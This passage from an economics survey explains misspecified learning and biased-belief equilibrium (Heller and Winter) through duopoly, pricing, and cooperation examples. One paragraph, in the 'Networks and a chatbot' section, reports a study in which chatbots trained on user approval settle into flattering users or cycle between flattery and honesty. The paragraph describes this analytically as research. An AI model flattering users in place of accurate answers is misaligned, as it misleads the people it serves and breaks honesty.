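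If firm 2 is instead certain that the slope is 1/2 and learns the intercept, its advantage lasts, and it again ends up as the leader, producing 1/2 while firm 1 produces 1/4. Murooka and Yamamoto show that the long-run outcome depends on whether the firm ends up thinking demand is flatter or steeper than it is. The rival's response also magnifies the effect of a small bias on the biased firm's output, by a factor of 4/3 in this duopoly.

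Now suppose that firm 2 is still certain that the slope is 1/2, but each firm assumes that the other shares its view of demand. In the first round, both firms believe that the intercept is 1, so firm 1 produces 1/3, firm 2 produces 2/3 and the price is zero. Firm 1 doesn't know that its rival has produced so much, so it concludes that demand is weak and cuts its output. The long-run quantities are again 1/4 and 1/2, which puts firm 2 in the leader's position. Firm 1 doesn't recognise this, because it now believes that the intercept is 3/4 and that both firms produce 1/4. Those beliefs imply a price of 1/4, which is the actual price.

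In joint work, whether one partner's overconfidence helps or hurts him can depend on whether the other partner knows about it. Suppose the partners' efforts are substitutes, and one partner overrates the team's ability, becomes pessimistic about the project and works less. If the other partner knows about his bias, she works more to compensate, which benefits him. If she doesn't know, she too blames the project for the poor output and works less, and both lose. Murooka and Yamamoto apply the same reasoning to a teacher who underrates girls' ability in mathematics and so puts less effort into teaching a girl. The girl doesn't notice the reduced effort and concludes from her results that girls are worse at mathematics.

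Players who assume that others think as they do can also drive each other's beliefs apart. In an example from Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, a team's average output is its capability minus θ times the total amount of shirking. The true θ is 0.8, and each partner shirks by 1 minus her estimate of it. Suppose one partner believes θ is 0.79 and the other believes it is 0.81. They shirk by 0.21 and 0.19, which lowers average output by 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The first thinks that both shirked by 0.21, so she infers a θ of 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. The second thinks that both shirked by 0.19 and infers about 0.84. Their estimates were 0.02 apart, but the values they infer from the new output are 0.08 apart.

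If the partners hold the same view of the team's capability, their beliefs about θ never separate and they learn it almost correctly. If their views of capability differ even slightly, the probability that they learn θ almost correctly is zero. When both consider only values of θ from 0.7 to 0.9, one ends up at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Murooka and Yamamoto caution that output would keep surprising players at these extremes, so they might eventually question their models.

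This instability depends on the game. In the duopoly with a known slope and an unknown intercept, the same calculation shows that the firms' evidence differs by only two thirds as much as their beliefs do, so the beliefs converge. Murooka and Yamamoto therefore state their result for "a class of games" in an August 2026 revision. The instability also depends on players misunderstanding each other. *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* studies polluters of a shared environment, one of whom is too optimistic about its quality. A small amount of optimism does little harm to learning if everyone knows about it.

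### Escapes from a steady state

Firms that estimate b as well as a can temporarily leave a steady state. Suppose that both vary their output by similar amounts and leave the rival out of their estimates. If ρ is the correlation between the two firms' variations, then whenever firm 1 produces one more unit, firm 2 on average produces ρ more. Firm 1 therefore estimates that

b = 1 + ρ,

and each firm's steady output is 1/(3 + ρ). This gives 1/3 for independent variation and 1/4 for perfectly correlated variation, the two cases described earlier.

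Suppose the firms now give more weight to recent rounds. If both happen to cut output at the same time, their estimates of b rise, so they cut again, and they take the joint cuts as further evidence that b is high. Output moves towards 1/4. Once it stops moving, most of the variation in the recent data is independent again, and the estimates and outputs gradually return to their earlier levels. Firms that weighted all rounds equally would respond less and less to such coincidences.

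Thomas Sargent described escapes of this kind in the inflation game in 1999, and In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent analysed them in 2002. In the numerical version used earlier, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. A government that doesn't separate surprises from anticipated changes estimates a slope of

0.5 × (variance of surprises) / (variance of surprises + variance of its own target).

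The government aims for inflation of about five times its estimate of this slope, which is 2.5% when the target is steady. If chance events lower the estimate, the government lowers its target and the public anticipates the change. Inflation then falls without a rise in unemployment, so the estimate falls further and inflation moves towards zero. When the target stops moving, surprises again account for most of the variation in inflation, and both the estimate and inflation rise back.

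Pricing algorithms can leave out the rival in the same way. In 2021, Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied algorithms that test prices without accounting for the competitor's. When profits contained little noise, the two algorithms' experiments became correlated and prices ended up above the competitive level. Cho and Williams found recurrent episodes of collusive prices among algorithms that keep re-estimating their models. In both cases, high prices arise without agreement or threat, as they do when the duopolists cut output together.

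### Networks and a chatbot

Leaving others out of a model is sometimes harmless. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, each of many players sees a noisy total of her neighbours' influence. A player who treats this total as a constant learns its average correctly and ends up at her Nash action. Her own action doesn't affect the total, so she can't misjudge her effect on it the way a duopolist who is wrong about b misjudges hers.

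The paper also concludes that players who watch only some of their neighbours deviate from Nash equilibrium. This doesn't seem to follow from its definitions, because the best-fitting coefficient it derives makes the predicted influence equal the actual influence, which again gives the Nash action. The conclusion would need a further restriction on what players can estimate. The paper's condition for learning to converge is that the players' reactions to one another die out as they pass round the network. For two players, the product of the slopes of their reactions must be less than 1 in absolute value.

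Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply these ideas to chatbots that flatter their users. They model the chatbot as a learner that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Depending on how feedback rewards each kind of answer, the chatbot either settles into flattery, as a stable Berk-Nash equilibrium, or cycles between flattery and honesty. They report that behavioural experiments on six families of language models, including GPT and DeepSeek, reproduced the predicted patterns. Only the chatbot learns in this theory, and the user's feedback follows a fixed rule, so it leaves out users who learn to discount praise or come to depend on it.

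## Wrong beliefs that pay: biased-belief equilibrium

In the models described so far, a player's belief has to agree with her observations, or at least fit them as well as her model allows. Heller and Winter drop this requirement. In a biased-belief equilibrium (BBE), the opponent's play may contradict a player's belief in every round, provided that no other way of forming beliefs would earn her more.

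### Biased-belief functions and the biased game

A biased-belief function ψ maps the opponent's actual strategy to the strategy the player thinks the opponent is playing. In the duopoly, a firm with ψ(q) = q sees its rival's output correctly, and a firm with ψ(q) = q/2 thinks its rival produces half as much as it does. If ψ(q) = 0 for every q, the firm always thinks its rival produces nothing. Heller and Winter call a function blind if, like this one, it gives the same belief whatever the opponent plays.

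They require the function to be continuous, so that a small change in the opponent's play cannot make the player's belief jump. Their main concept also requires the function to be monotone. If the rival produces more, a firm can misjudge the size of the increase or miss it altogether, but it cannot believe that the rival now produces less. In a game with a finite list of actions, monotonicity means that when the opponent shifts towards one action, the player does not think any other action has become more likely.

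Once both players have such functions, they play what Heller and Winter call the biased game. Player i chooses her strategy as if her payoff were

π_i(s_i, ψ_i(s_j)),

where π_i is her true payoff function, s_i is her own strategy and s_j is the opponent's. An equilibrium of the biased game is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to what that player thinks the other is doing. The players then receive their true payoffs. Suppose, for example, that firm 1 sees half of its rival's output and firm 2 sees correctly. Then q1 = (1 − q2/2)/2 and q2 = (1 − q1)/2, which gives quantities of 3/7 and 2/7. Firm 1 earns about 0.122 and firm 2 about 0.082, whereas each would earn 0.111 if both saw correctly.

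The theory has two stages. Each player first has a biased-belief function, and the players then play an equilibrium of the biased game that the two functions create. In a biased-belief equilibrium (BBE), neither player could raise her true payoff by having a different function, given that the opponent may respond to her new behaviour.

### Three beliefs in the duopoly

The table shows the firms' profits when each has one of three functions: it sees its rival's output correctly, always believes that output to be 1/3, or always believes it to be 0. Each cell lists firm 1's profit first.

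| Firm 1's belief | Firm 2 sees correctly | Firm 2 always believes 1/3 | Firm 2 always believes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees correctly | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| Always 1/3 | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/18, 1/12 |
| Always 0 | 1/8, 1/16 | 1/12, 1/18 | 0, 0 |

If both firms have correct beliefs, they produce the Nash quantities. But either firm would gain if it came to believe that its rival produces nothing. As shown earlier, it would then produce 1/2 and earn the leader's profit of 1/8. Correct beliefs on both sides are therefore not a BBE, even in the weakest version of the concept.

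Blind beliefs fixed at 1/3 lead to the same quantities, and these beliefs are stable. A firm that became convinced that its rival produced nothing would again produce 1/2, but the rival would still produce 1/3, so the firm's profit would fall to 1/12. No other belief function would raise its profit either, because 1/3 is already the best reply to 1/3. Heller and Winter interpret the firm that sees correctly as one that watches for changes in its opponent and adjusts to them. The blind firm understands its opponent's usual behaviour but ignores signs of change, so its opponent cannot pressure it into producing less.

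The leader's outcome is also a BBE, in which firm 1 always believes that its rival produces 0 and firm 2 has correct beliefs. Firm 2 earns only 1/16, but it cannot earn more because firm 1 produces 1/2 regardless of what firm 2 does. Firm 1 cannot do better either, since 1/8 is the most a firm can earn against a rival that best-replies to its output. If both firms always believed 0, the price would fall to zero and each would gain by switching to correct beliefs. Either firm could be the one with the biased belief, and the theory does not predict which.

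Heller and Winter prove that every game has a BBE in which one player has a blind belief and earns as much as she could by committing to a strategy first, while the other has correct beliefs and best-replies. The player with the blind belief can commit only to undominated strategies, meaning those that are best replies to some belief.

### Three versions of the equilibrium

When a player's function changes, the new biased game may have several equilibria, some better for her than others. Heller and Winter define three versions of their concept, which differ in how they treat this possibility:

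- In a weak BBE, a player who switched to any other function would do no better in at least one equilibrium of the new biased game.
- In a strong BBE, both players' functions are monotone, and a player who switched would do no better in any equilibrium of the new biased game.
- In a BBE without qualification, both functions are monotone, and a player who switched would do no better in at least one plausible equilibrium of the new biased game.

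A version of the hawk-dove game shows what makes an equilibrium implausible. Two players each decide whether to share a resource or fight for it. They get 2 each if both share and nothing if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 3 and the other gets 1. A player who thinks the opponent shares half the time expects 1.5 from either action. Suppose both players hold this belief blindly and both in fact share.

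Now suppose player 1 switches to the belief that player 2 always shares, so he fights. Player 2 still thinks he shares half the time, so both of her actions are still best replies. The new biased game therefore has one equilibrium in which she keeps sharing and he gets 3, and another in which she starts fighting and he gets 0. The equilibrium in which she fights is enough to make mutual sharing a weak BBE. Heller and Winter call this equilibrium implausible, because player 2 perceives no change in player 1 and her old action is still optimal, yet she changes her behaviour just when he does. If it is ruled out, player 1 gains by switching, so mutual sharing is not a BBE.

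No other monotone beliefs can sustain mutual sharing. A player is willing to share with someone who always shares only if she believes he shares at most half the time. If her belief is monotone, she cannot think he shares more often when he switches to fighting, so she is still willing to share and he can take advantage of her by fighting.

### Results that hold in every game

Every Nash equilibrium is the outcome of some BBE. One such BBE gives each player a blind belief in the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so both beliefs are correct. If one player switches to another belief function, the other can keep playing the same strategy. The switcher was already earning the most she could against that strategy, so she cannot gain. Every game in Heller and Winter's framework therefore has a BBE.

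A BBE is strong if each player's strategy is her only best reply. Otherwise it may not be, as in the A-or-B game when both players pick A half the time. A player who became convinced that her opponent always picks B would pick A. Her opponent would still be indifferent, so he might happen to switch to B at the same moment, which would raise her payoff from 1/2 to 1. Only the strong version of the concept takes this coincidence into account.

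Biased beliefs make no difference to the outcome when one player has a strictly dominant strategy, one that is better than every alternative whatever the opponent does. She plays it whatever she believes. If her opponent did not play a best reply to it, he would gain by switching to correct beliefs, so the outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whether or not the other cooperates, so both defect in every biased-belief equilibrium.

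This result also shows that a false belief is a weaker commitment than a contract. In the following game, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Player 1 always does better with Bottom, so player 2 chooses Left and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 could sign a contract to choose Top, player 2 would choose Right and player 1 would get 3. No belief about player 2 can have the same effect, because none would make player 1 want to choose Top.

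In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, biased beliefs cannot change the equilibrium payoffs. Each player has a value, which is the payoff she gets in any Nash equilibrium, and she can always get at least that much by best-replying to the opponent's actual play. If she were getting less, she would gain by switching to correct beliefs, so neither player can fall below her value in equilibrium. Since the payoffs have a fixed sum, neither can rise above it.

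The players' strategies can still change. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that one player sees correctly and always plays rock, while the other believes, whatever he does, that he plays all three actions equally often, and she plays all three equally often herself. They win equally often. She could beat rock every time with paper, but if her belief changed and she started playing paper, he would see it and switch to scissors. Heller and Winter show that these beliefs and strategies form a BBE, although neither player would always play rock in a Nash equilibrium.

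In any BBE, even a weak one, a player earns at least what she would get by best-replying to whichever of the opponent's undominated strategies is worst for her. Otherwise, she could do better by switching to correct beliefs. In the duopoly, no belief makes a firm produce more than 1/2, so this minimum is 1/16, which is what the follower earns in the leader's outcome.

### Why the restrictions are needed

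In repeated games, a folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. Heller and Winter prove similar results for biased-belief equilibrium (BBE) when they relax either monotonicity or the exclusion of implausible equilibria.

Their Proposition 8 keeps monotonicity but uses the weak test. It applies to every game with two actions per player, and to larger games in which each player has a best reply that mixes all her undominated actions. In these games, any pair of undominated strategies that gives both players at least their minimum payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome. As in the sharing example, the proof gives each player a blind belief that leaves her indifferent between her undominated actions, so she can punish an opponent who deviates even though she sees no change in the opponent's behaviour. In the sharing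 game the minimum is 1, so any mixture of sharing and fighting that gives each player at least 1 would qualify.

Proposition 9 keeps the strong test but drops monotonicity. It covers many games in which players choose numbers, including the duopoly, and allows any pair of undominated strategies that gives both players more than their minimum. The firms can then reach the quantities that maximise joint profit, 1/4 each. Suppose that each has the function ψ(q) = 1 − 2q for outputs up to 1/2, and ψ(q) = 0 above that. If its rival produces q, a firm with this function produces

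(1 − (1 − 2q))/2 = q.

It therefore matches any output up to 1/2. A rival that produces q earns q(1 − 2q), which is highest at q = 1/4, where it equals 1/8. But the matching depends on a strange mistake. When the rival raises output from 1/4 to 3/8, the firm thinks the rival has cut output from 1/2 to 1/4.

These quantities cannot be a BBE if the belief functions are monotone. Firm 1 could switch to a fixed belief that firm 2 produces 1/4, and would then produce 3/8. Firm 2 would not think that firm 1 had cut its output, so it would not raise its own, and firm 1 would earn at least 9/64 instead of 8/64.

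Heller and Winter also show how a non-monotone belief can support cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. Either player can also withdraw, in which case both get 0. Suppose each player recognises defection but mistakes cooperation for withdrawal. A player whose opponent cooperates then expects 0 whatever she does, so she is willing to cooperate. If her opponent defects with any probability, she notices and defects, which leaves him with at most 1.

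This arrangement meets the strong version's payoff requirement but not its monotonicity requirement. A monotone function that turned certain cooperation into certain withdrawal would have to turn every other strategy into certain withdrawal too. A player with such a function would keep cooperating with an opponent who defected, and get a payoff of 11. The example is therefore better evidence that beliefs need to be restricted than that people with plausible biases would cooperate.

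Even without these restrictions, BBE allows fewer outcomes than the folk theorem for repeated games. Patient duopolists who repeat the game could sustain profits below 1/16 by threatening to produce so much that the price fell to zero, but no belief about a single round would lead a firm to produce that much. With both restrictions, BBE allows even fewer outcomes, and which ones remain depends on whether the players' choices are strategic complements or substitutes.

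### How BBE differs from conjectural equilibrium

In a conjectural equilibrium, players can also best-reply to wrong beliefs, but those beliefs must correctly predict the feedback they receive. A BBE leaves out feedback and, unlike a conjectural equilibrium, specifies what a player would believe for everything her opponent might do. It allows a belief only if no other would give her a higher payoff.

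Whether a BBE outcome is also a conjectural equilibrium depends on the players' feedback. In the leader's outcome, Firm 1 expects a price of 1/2 and gets 1/4, so the outcome can be a conjectural equilibrium only if Firm 1 sees neither the price nor its own profit. With no feedback, any pair of undominated strategies is a conjectural equilibrium, so every BBE outcome is a conjectural equilibrium for some kind of feedback. If the players see each other's actions, only Nash equilibria are conjectural equilibria, while BBE also allows other outcomes.

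Heller and Winter also compare BBE with rationalizable conjectural equilibrium, which Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proposed in 1994 and which also requires players to reason about each other's motives. In the duopoly, neither firm would produce more than 1/2, so neither would produce less than 1/4, so neither would produce more than 3/8, and so on until only 1/3 is left. This rules out the leader's outcome even without feedback. Firm 2 would produce nothing only if it expected firm 1 to produce at least 1, and firm 1 would never do that. So to be stubborn, firm 1 has to ignore both its rival's output and the reasons for it. But in the sharing game, rationalizable conjectural equilibrium without informative feedback permits mutual sharing, which BBE excludes.

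### The objection from visible evidence

In a repeated game, the stubborn firm gets the same evidence against its belief every round, because it knows the demand curve and can infer its rival's output from the price. A player who can see or infer her opponent's real play should correct her belief. Heller and Winter's definition of the functions makes this problem harder to ignore, because a firm that always believes its rival produces half as much as it really does must somehow register the real output to halve it.

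Heller and Winter reply that the belief works as a commitment. They accept that learning may correct a belief when the evidence is decisive or the belief harms its holder, but argue that learning can reinforce a belief that changes the opponent's behaviour in the holder's favour. This requires the holder to be committed to acting on the belief and the opponent to respond to the resulting behaviour. They suggest that people may commit themselves by relying on slanted newspapers or biased experts, by following an ideology, or by having a trait such as naivety, all of which can also reveal their beliefs to others. Heller and Winter do not model how such beliefs form or how people become bound to them, and rely instead on an evolutionary argument in which people copy the beliefs of those who do well.

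The objection does not apply to blind beliefs that support a Nash equilibrium, because those beliefs are correct about what the opponent does. It applies when the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since at least one player must then be wrong about behaviour that occurs in every round. The reply does not fully explain how one person keeps such a belief. Firm 1 expects a profit of 1/4 and gets 1/8, so it finds its results disappointing. If it understood that its stubbornness made firm 2 produce less, it would know that firm 2 was producing something. It would then no longer hold the false belief, though it might still choose to produce 1/2. The advantage of the belief can therefore explain why stubborn firms prosper, but it cannot be firm 1's reason for keeping the belief.

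A patient firm may not need the false belief. Suppose firm 1 knows the truth and produces 1/2 every round, firm 2 replies with 1/4, and both would return to the Nash quantities if firm 1 ever produced anything else. The gain from moving to 3/8 and the later losses are the same as in the earlier example where each firm produces 1/4, so firm 1 would keep producing 1/2 if it valued next round's profit at least 9/17 as much as this round's. A false belief gives a firm an extra benefit only if the firm is too impatient to resist the immediate gain, or if its opponents would not respond to its past conduct.

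The reply is more convincing for errors that the data do not contradict, such as the belief, described earlier, that each extra unit lowers the price by only 1/2. That belief also earns a firm the leader's profit against a rival with correct beliefs. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* describes Heller and Winter's approach as reduced-form and possibly non-Bayesian, because it allows any rule for turning the opponent's play into a belief. Most of that paper's own results concern players who know each other's strategies, are wrong only about the game, and update by Bayes' rule within their models.

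### Hiring someone who is wrong

Heller and Winter also interpret BBE as a situation in which one person makes the error and another benefits from it. The owner of each firm chooses a manager with a certain biased-belief function. The managers see each other's biases and then choose quantities. Owners care about true profit, while managers maximise profit as they perceive it. Heller and Winter prove that the weak BBEs are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria of this four-person game, where everyone's plan is optimal at every stage. The other two versions of BBE correspond to stricter forms of subgame-perfect equilibrium.

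Under this interpretation, an owner who knows her manager is wrong can still have a good reason to keep him, provided she cannot secretly overrule him. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1's owner would like her manager to produce 3/8, but if firm 2 had expected that order, it would not have cut back so far. The manager must also keep misreading the prices he sees. Delegation explains why nobody else corrects or dismisses him, but it doesn't stop him from noticing his mistake from those prices.

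Economists have studied the hiring of biased managers. Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, find that owners hire aggressive managers whether the firms compete on price or on quantity. In the classic literature on delegation, by contrast, owners who compete on price reward their managers as if costs were higher than they are, which raises prices. The result also depends on what owners expect of each other. Choi (2025), in *Biased Managers and Endogenous Delegation*, finds equilibria under price competition in which only one firm delegates to a manager with a biased view of demand.

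An error in estimating demand can persist more easily than a false belief about a visible rival. In *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, Berman and Heller (2020) study firms that hire analysts to estimate how strongly sales respond to price. In their example, two firms with no costs sell competing products. Each firm's daily sales equal 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price, plus or minus a daily shock. A naive analyst compares sales on days with and without a discount, but does not allow for employees' preference for offering discounts on quiet days, when they have time to post the new prices. If a discount of 1 raises sales by 1, but the shock lowers sales by 0.2 on discount days and raises them by 0.2 on other days, the analyst estimates a rise of only 0.6.

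A firm that underestimates its customers' sensitivity to price charges more, and its rival then raises its own price too.

| Analysts | Prices (firm 1, firm 2) | Profits (firm 1, firm 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 16.7, 16.7 | 278, 278 |
| Firm 1 naive, firm 2 correct | 21.9, 18.8 | 287, 352 |
| Both naive | 25, 25 | 375, 375 |

Each firm earns more with a naive analyst, whichever kind its rival has. Berman and Heller suppose that firms are more likely to replace their analysts when profits are low, so firms could end up with naive analysts without anyone understanding why such analysts raise profits. The published version, *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025), applies the argument to biased algorithms.

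The naive analyst's mistake comes from how the firm collects its data, so more data of the same kind would not reveal it. An owner who discovered the mistake would be tempted to correct it. With the naive analyst, the firm earns 375 when both firms charge 25. If it cuts its price to 20, the best reply under the true demand, it earns 400 until its rival reacts. Once prices have adjusted to its new view of demand, it earns 352. The error is therefore worth keeping only for an owner who expects the rival to adjust and cares enough about profits after that.

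## Which biases are stable in which games

Naive analysts raised both firms' profits when the firms competed on price. In the duopoly, where firms choose quantities, the firm that always believed its rival produced nothing raised its own profit and lowered its rival's. The outcomes differ because a firm that raises its price gives its rival a reason to charge more too, while a firm that raises its output gives its rival a reason to produce less. Heller and Winter use this contrast to work out, for whole classes of games, whether players in a BBE see their opponents as better or worse for them than they really are.

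### Complements, substitutes and opposing cases

Their results cover games in which each player chooses a number, such as a price or an amount of effort, and a higher choice by one player always raises the other's payoff. They call this number the player's investment. If a higher choice always hurts the opponent, reversing the scale makes the game fit. In the duopoly, a firm's investment is its unused capacity, s = 1 − q, because each firm gains when its rival leaves more capacity idle. A game with two actions also fits if the number is the probability of choosing the action that helps the opponent.

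Heller and Winter also require that a player's extra gain from investing a little more always rises, or always falls, as the opponent invests more. This gives three classes of game:

- With strategic complements, each player wants to invest more when the other invests more. Price competition is an example.
- With strategic substitutes, each player wants to invest less when the other invests more. The duopoly is an example.
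- With opposing differences, player 1 wants to invest more when player 2 invests more, but player 2 wants to invest less when player 1 invests more.

The cross-partial derivative ∂²π_i/∂s_i∂s_j is positive for both players with complements, negative for both with substitutes, and positive for player 1 but negative for player 2 in the opposing case.

Since each player's investment always helps the other, wishful thinking means believing that the opponent invests more than she actually does, and pessimism means believing that she invests less.

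### The three propositions

Two conditions from the previous section apply to all three classes: neither player uses a dominated strategy, and each gets at least the minimum payoff that correct beliefs would guarantee. Propositions 4, 5 and 6 add a condition on how each player's investment compares with her best reply to what the opponent actually does.

| Class | Investment compared with the true best reply | Belief about the opponent |
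|---|---|---|
| Complements (Proposition 4) | Both invest at least as much | Wishful thinking |
| Substitutes (Proposition 5) | Both invest at most as much | Wishful thinking |
| Opposing differences (Proposition 6) | Player 1 invests at most as much, player 2 at least as much | Pessimism |

The argument for complements starts with a player who invests less than her best reply. Suppose she switches to a belief that makes her invest slightly more. This moves her closer to her best reply, so she gains even if her opponent doesn't change his investment. His belief function is monotone, so he cannot think that she has cut her investment. He therefore has no reason to cut his, and any response he makes can only help her. Since she gains by switching, the original beliefs were not a BBE.

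Investing more than the best reply can be stable. A player who does so would gain directly by cutting back, but she would lose if her opponent noticed and cut back too. Under the belief function that Heller and Winter use in their proof, the opponent ignores any increase in her investment and overreacts to any reduction.

With substitutes, by contrast, only underinvestment can last, because a player who invests more than her best reply gains by cutting back, and a cut never makes her opponent invest less. In the opposing case, player 1 benefits from investing less because player 2 then invests more, while player 2 benefits from investing more because player 1 then also invests more.

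The beliefs follow from these choices:

- With complements, wishful thinking makes a player invest more, which leads the opponent to invest more.
- With substitutes, wishful thinking makes a player invest less, which also leads the opponent to invest more.
- In the opposing case, pessimism makes player 1 invest less and player 2 invest more. Each of these changes leads the other player to invest more.

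A stable bias pushes its holder in the direction that makes the opponent more helpful. The only exception is a player whose strategy is already at the top or bottom of the available range, who can hold the opposite bias if it does not change what she does.

Conversely, any pair of undominated strategies that meets the condition on investment is a BBE outcome if it gives both players more than a threshold payoff. This threshold is the same minimum as before if each player's payoff function is strictly concave in her own strategy, but it can be higher otherwise.

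Heller and Winter predict that cooperation is easier to sustain with complements than with substitutes, and experimenters have tested this prediction. With complements, neither player invests less than in the lowest Nash equilibrium, so biased beliefs cannot make the outcome worse than that equilibrium. With substitutes, the two players cannot both invest more than they do in every Nash equilibrium, so outcomes that are much better for both are impossible.

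### Two shops on a street

Heller and Winter's main example of complements is a standard model of price competition. Customers live evenly spread along a street of length 1, with a shop at each end. Each customer buys one item and pays its price plus a travel cost of t times the distance to the shop. Here t is 1, the items cost nothing to make, and each shop can set any price from 0 to M = 3.

A customer at distance x from shop 1 is indifferent between the shops when s1 + x = s2 + 1 − x. Shop 1 therefore sells (1 + s2 − s1)/2 and earns

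s1(1 + s2 − s1)/2.

Its best reply is (1 + s2)/2. In the Nash equilibrium both shops charge 1, split the customers equally and earn 1/2 each.

Now suppose that when a rival charges a price s between 0.5 and 2, each shop believes the rival charges 2s − 1. If s is above that range, the shop believes the rival charges 3, and if s is below it, 0. Within that range, the shop's best reply is (1 + 2s − 1)/2 = s, so it matches its rival's price. If both shops charge 2, each believes the other charges 3, and 2 is the best reply to 3. Each earns 1, twice the Nash profit.

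Neither shop can gain from a different belief. If a different belief led one shop to lower its price to s, between 0.5 and 2, its rival would also charge s, and the shop would earn s/2, which is less than 1. If it charged less than 0.5, its rival would charge 0.5, and it would earn less than 0.25. If it charged a price s above 2, its rival would stay at 2, and it would earn s(3 − s)/2, which is also less than 1.

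This stability depends on how the belief responds to price cuts. A shop that always believed its rival charged 3 would also charge 2, but its rival could then cut its price to 1.5, take three quarters of the customers and earn 1.125. The belief 2s − 1 prevents this by exaggerating changes. When the rival cuts its price from 2 to 1.5, the shop thinks the price has fallen from 3 to 2 and cuts its own price to 1.5 as well.

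More generally, if each shop overestimates the other's price by x, for x between 0 and 1, both charge 1 + x and earn (1 + x)/2. They therefore earn more when both are more wishful. But if one is more wishful than the other, the more wishful shop earns less than its rival. In the leader's outcome, for example, shop 1 always believes its rival charges 2, so it charges 1.5, while shop 2 has correct beliefs and charges 1.25.

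| Beliefs | Prices (shop 1, shop 2) | Profits (shop 1, shop 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shop 1 always believes 2, shop 2 correct | 1.5, 1.25 | 0.563, 0.781 |
| Both believe 2s − 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Shop 1's optimism leads both shops to charge more, but shop 2 charges slightly less than shop 1 and so wins more of the customers. The difference between their profits is

(s1 − s2)(1 − s1 − s2)/2,

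which is negative whenever shop 1 is the dearer of the two and the prices add up to more than 1. Shop 1 still has no reason to change, because with a correct belief it would end up at the Nash price and earn only 0.5.

Heller and Winter compare wishful thinking here to a public good, which benefits everyone but costs its provider more than it costs the others. When they say the outcome improves social welfare, they count only the shops' profits. Every customer still buys one item, so the shops' whole gain comes from customers, who pay twice as much when the price is 2 as when it is 1.

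### Small errors with large effects

A slight bias can transform the outcome. In one of Heller and Winter's examples, two partners choose efforts between 0 and 1, and each earns the product of their efforts minus a cost that rises with the square of her own effort. With suitable numbers, each partner's best reply is 0.9 times the other's effort. If one chooses 0.9, the other prefers 0.81, then the first prefers 0.73, and so on. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither makes any effort and both earn nothing.

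Suppose each partner overestimates the other's effort by a ninth. If her partner works at 0.9, she thinks he works at 1 and replies with 0.9. Both then work at 0.9 and earn 0.36. If one of them worked less, the other would match the lower effort, and both would earn less.

The traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, has a similar structure. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value, which in this version is a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two values, but if the values differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. An owner who is certain that the other will name a particular value above 1 does best by naming 1 less than that value, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 1.

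Heller and Winter support claims of 99 with a belief function that moves half of the probability on 99 to 100. An owner whose counterpart claims 99 thus believes that he is equally likely to claim 99 or 100. Her expected payoffs are then:

- 100 from claiming 99, since she would get 99 or 101
- 100 from claiming 98, since she would get 100 in either case
- 98.5 from claiming 100, since she would get 97 or 100.

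She is therefore willing to claim 99. If both do so, each receives 99, where the Nash equilibrium gives them 1.

An owner could get 100 by claiming 98 while the other owner kept claiming 99. But if he sometimes claimed 98 and otherwise 99, she would recognise the lower claims. Against that mixture, 98 would look strictly better to her than 99, so she would stop claiming 99 and his advantage would disappear. Heller and Winter note that a claim of 99 also fits a simpler theory of human error, in which a player expects the opponent to pick the obvious number, 100, and chooses the best reply to that. They suggest that such shallow reasoning may survive because it benefits the player.

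In the stag hunt, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. It is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares. It is also stable for wishful hunters to randomize between the two, hunting the stag less often than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

### The duopoly in unused capacity

With substitutes, wishful thinking has the opposite effect on joint profits. Written in terms of unused capacity, firm 1's profit in the duopoly is

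(1 − s1)(s1 + s2 − 1),

and its best reply is 1 − s2/2. In the Nash equilibrium each firm leaves 2/3 unused. A wishful firm thinks that its rival leaves more capacity idle than it does, which means that it underestimates the rival's output. It expects a higher price, so it produces more itself.

If each firm overestimates the other's unused capacity, s, by x, then s = 1 − (s + x)/2, which gives s = (2 − x)/3. Each firm therefore produces (1 + x)/3.

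| Overestimate of rival's unused capacity, x | Unused capacity of each firm | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.28 | 0.573 | 0.427 | 0.063 |

The table stops at 0.28 because a larger bias would push profits below the minimum of 1/16.

A simple rule supports the case in which x is 0.2. Suppose each firm always believes that its rival produces 0.2 less than it really does, or nothing if the rival's output is below 0.2. A firm whose rival produces q then produces

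(1 − (q − 0.2))/2 = 0.6 − q/2.

Against this response, a rival that produces q ≥ 0.2 earns q(0.4 − q/2), which is highest at q = 0.4. Below 0.2 it earns at most 0.06. So neither firm would gain from a different belief, even though each earns 0.08 and would earn 0.111 if both saw each other correctly. If only one firm corrected its error, it would cut its output to about 0.267, its rival would expand to about 0.467, and the corrected firm's profit would fall from 0.08 to about 0.071.

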